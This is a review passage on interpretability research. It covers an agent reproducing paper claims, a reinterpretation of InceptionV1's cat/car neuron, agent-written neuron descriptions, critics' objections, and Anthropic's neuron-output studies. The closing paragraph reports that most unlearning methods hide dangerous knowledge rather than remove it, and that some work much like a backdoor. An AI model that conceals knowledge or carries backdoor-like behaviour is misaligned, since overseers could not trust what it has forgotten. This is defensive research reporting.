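Mechanist has better evidence that it can test ideas. Wang, Fang and colleagues gave it, Claude Code and AI Scientist the main claims of 16 recent interpretability papers. The systems had to design and run their own experiments, without access to the papers or their code. Three human experts then graded the work against a checklist:

| What the experts graded | Mechanist's score |
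|---|---|
| Use of data | 87.2% |
| Design of the experiments | 83.3% |
| Running of the experiments | 92.2% |
| Analysis of the results | 86.5% |

Claude Code scored about 9 to 13 points lower than Mechanist, and AI Scientist scored 31 to 38 points lower. Two language models that graded the same work also put Mechanist first, but by a smaller margin. One experiment called for a particular way of steering a model. Mechanist used it, but Claude Code substituted another method and didn't tune its strength. AI Scientist often used its budget dealing with missing software and badly organised datasets, and many of its runs ended with little more than a minimal working program.

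These percentages are checklist scores for how well each system did the research, not the share of claims it reproduced. A system could score well with a result that differed from the original if it explained the difference plausibly. Mechanist fell furthest below its overall score on safety papers, where it scored 67.4% and Claude Code scored 48.2%.

Results from the 16 target papers may also have leaked through the knowledge graph, which stores findings from about 13,000 studies. Wang, Fang and colleagues don't report removing those papers from it. Even without a leak, every system began with a claim people had already made, so the reproductions don't show whether Mechanist can come up with new ones.

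### The cat and car neuron

The other candidate is a new interpretation of a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. It was the best-known example in 2020 when researchers including Nick Cammarata and Chris Olah presented evidence that single neurons can respond to unrelated things. The usual explanation became superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores unrelated concepts in the same ones.

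In October 2026, Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a misreading. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, the neuron responds to a V shape that cat faces and car fronts share. *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见* (高, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that pointed fox faces, flames and V-shaped jets of water from a fireboat also activate it. Round faces, balls and wheels suppress it.

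Researchers had probably missed the shape because of how they visualised neurons. The standard method generates an image that activates a neuron as strongly as possible. InceptionV1 had learned from many animal photos, so these images tended to include whiskers and fur even when the neuron was responding to something else. According to 高, Cammarata's team kept the generated images closer to the way real photos activate the neuron. The team also looked at what suppresses the neuron most.

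A person seems to have proposed the V shape. 高 mentions that Cammarata returned to the neurons with a team of agents, but describes the agents' work only for a second example, a circuit in which information about cars seemed to be hidden in neurons for dogs. The agents traced connections and ran ablations in that circuit, and the team concluded that the supposed dog neurons detect symmetrical objects that face the camera. Neither news report credits an agent with either idea, and in the essay Cammarata presents the reinterpretation as his own change of mind.

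The example is still relevant to widening the hypothesis space, because it shows that experts can overlook a simple hypothesis for years. An agent given the old visualisations might well have made the same mistake. The change was in the tool, which suggests that better tools can widen the hypothesis space whether a person or an agent uses them.

The V-shape interpretation also needs testing, because someone who searches the images that most activate a neuron for a shared shape may find one by chance. A fair test would fix the V-shape description first and then use it to predict the neuron's responses to new images, such as cats with rounded outlines and V-shaped objects that don't resemble a cat or car. Repeating the search on a randomly initialised InceptionV1, as in the studies that Méloux and colleagues review, would show how often such patterns occur by chance.

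### Related meanings that grow like branches

Cammarata proposes that neurons which seem to mix unrelated concepts have usually developed by "recursive generalization", in which a neuron starts with one meaning, adds related ones, and then adds meanings related to those. One neuron in a language model first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

This explanation is easy to apply after the fact. 高 illustrates it with a neuron that spreads from rapeseed flowers to yellow things, round things, dogs in fields of flowers, and eventually broccoli. A few steps of association can connect almost any two concepts, so finding a chain is weak evidence that the network followed it. The order of events during training is a better test because, if the explanation is right, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself". Cammarata reports that the pattern holds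 wherever he has watched neurons grow.

Changing the size of the network also helps distinguish the two explanations. If superposition is responsible, smaller networks should combine more unrelated concepts. Cammarata trained versions of an improved image model across a 300-fold range of sizes and found that neurons in the small ones covered broader concepts instead. For example, a single neuron might respond to every kind of car, while a large network has separate neurons for different kinds. The result could have supported superposition, but the test relies on a person's judgement of which concepts belong together.

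### Agents that describe neurons at scale

Cammarata wants researchers to study networks directly and run experiments "at agentic scale". The clearest example so far is Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper that Goodfire published in November. Agents experimented on neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open language model, and wrote a short description of each one. The researchers then tested the descriptions in three ways:

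- A language model used them to tell passages that activate a neuron from random passages, with 95% accuracy.
- A language model used them to simulate a neuron's strong activations. Putting the simulated values into the network recovered 73% of the recoverable damage from removing the neuron.
- A language model used them to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

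The first test is fairly easy to pass. Random text seldom mentions Colorado, so a description as vague as "places in the western United States" could score well for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. The simulation is more convincing because it tests whether the description captures the parts of the neuron's behavior that the rest of the network depends on.

Agents proposed the descriptions in this project, and most are probably new to the literature, but a description such as "Colorado" isn't hard for a person to think of. The project widens the range of descriptions considered mainly because agents can try far more of them than people could, which may eventually produce a few strange ones.

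Automated tools also made mistakes that a person had to correct. One tool reported that a neuron that responds to the *Titanic* also had unrelated functions. Cammarata found that many of the supposedly unrelated cases involved predicting that the next word would be "boat". The tool missed this because it used only the preceding text.

### What the critics dispute

Several researchers objected to the scale of Cammarata's claims. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the big picture. Cammarata accepted that some readers had taken the claims too far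 and that it is still unclear how important combinations of neurons are.

Cammarata notes that the estimate that about 90% of neurons have one main function also depends on how many weak activations are included and what counts as a single concept. For strong activations in smaller samples, he estimates that about 97% of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. Tigges and colleagues agree that some neurons have several unrelated meanings.

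testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, argues that the choice of text matters more than these percentages. A description that works on ordinary documents may fail in the unusual situations where people most need to predict a model's behaviour. The post suggests testing nonsense, attempts to get around safety training, and invented patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. An agent that wrote its own test inputs could do much of this cheaply.

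inneratom-ai raises a problem specific to the model Goodfire tested. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small groups of neurons. In two other models of this kind, neurons looked selective largely because the router had already sorted the tokens. Grouping the tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead made the neurons look almost as selective. inneratom-ai hasn't yet run this check on Goodfire's model, where the choice of group depends less on the token itself.

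The idea of returning to neurons also came from researchers. Arora and colleagues published their evidence for it in January 2026, nine months before the essay appeared.

### Neurons with a shared output

Anthropic's work in November, which used a different model and method, gave the neuron approach some independent support. Shone and Dunlap looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and in another about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely, but an automated description of its inputs didn't mention John.

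As with the V shape, two seemingly unrelated responses had something in common. Many of the agents tested so far describe only inputs, so they would be unlikely to propose this explanation. Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

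Their finding that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once is narrower than Cammarata's claim, because it doesn't rule out a neuron contributing unrelated concepts in different contexts.

Shone and Dunlap's second post, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), used a Claude agent or a simple similarity search to choose neurons for safety work. The chosen neurons detected harmful text better than a keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They also helped explain "unlearning", which is meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and some worked much like a backdoor. The agent picked useful neurons from a very large number, but people had chosen the question and how to read each neuron's output.
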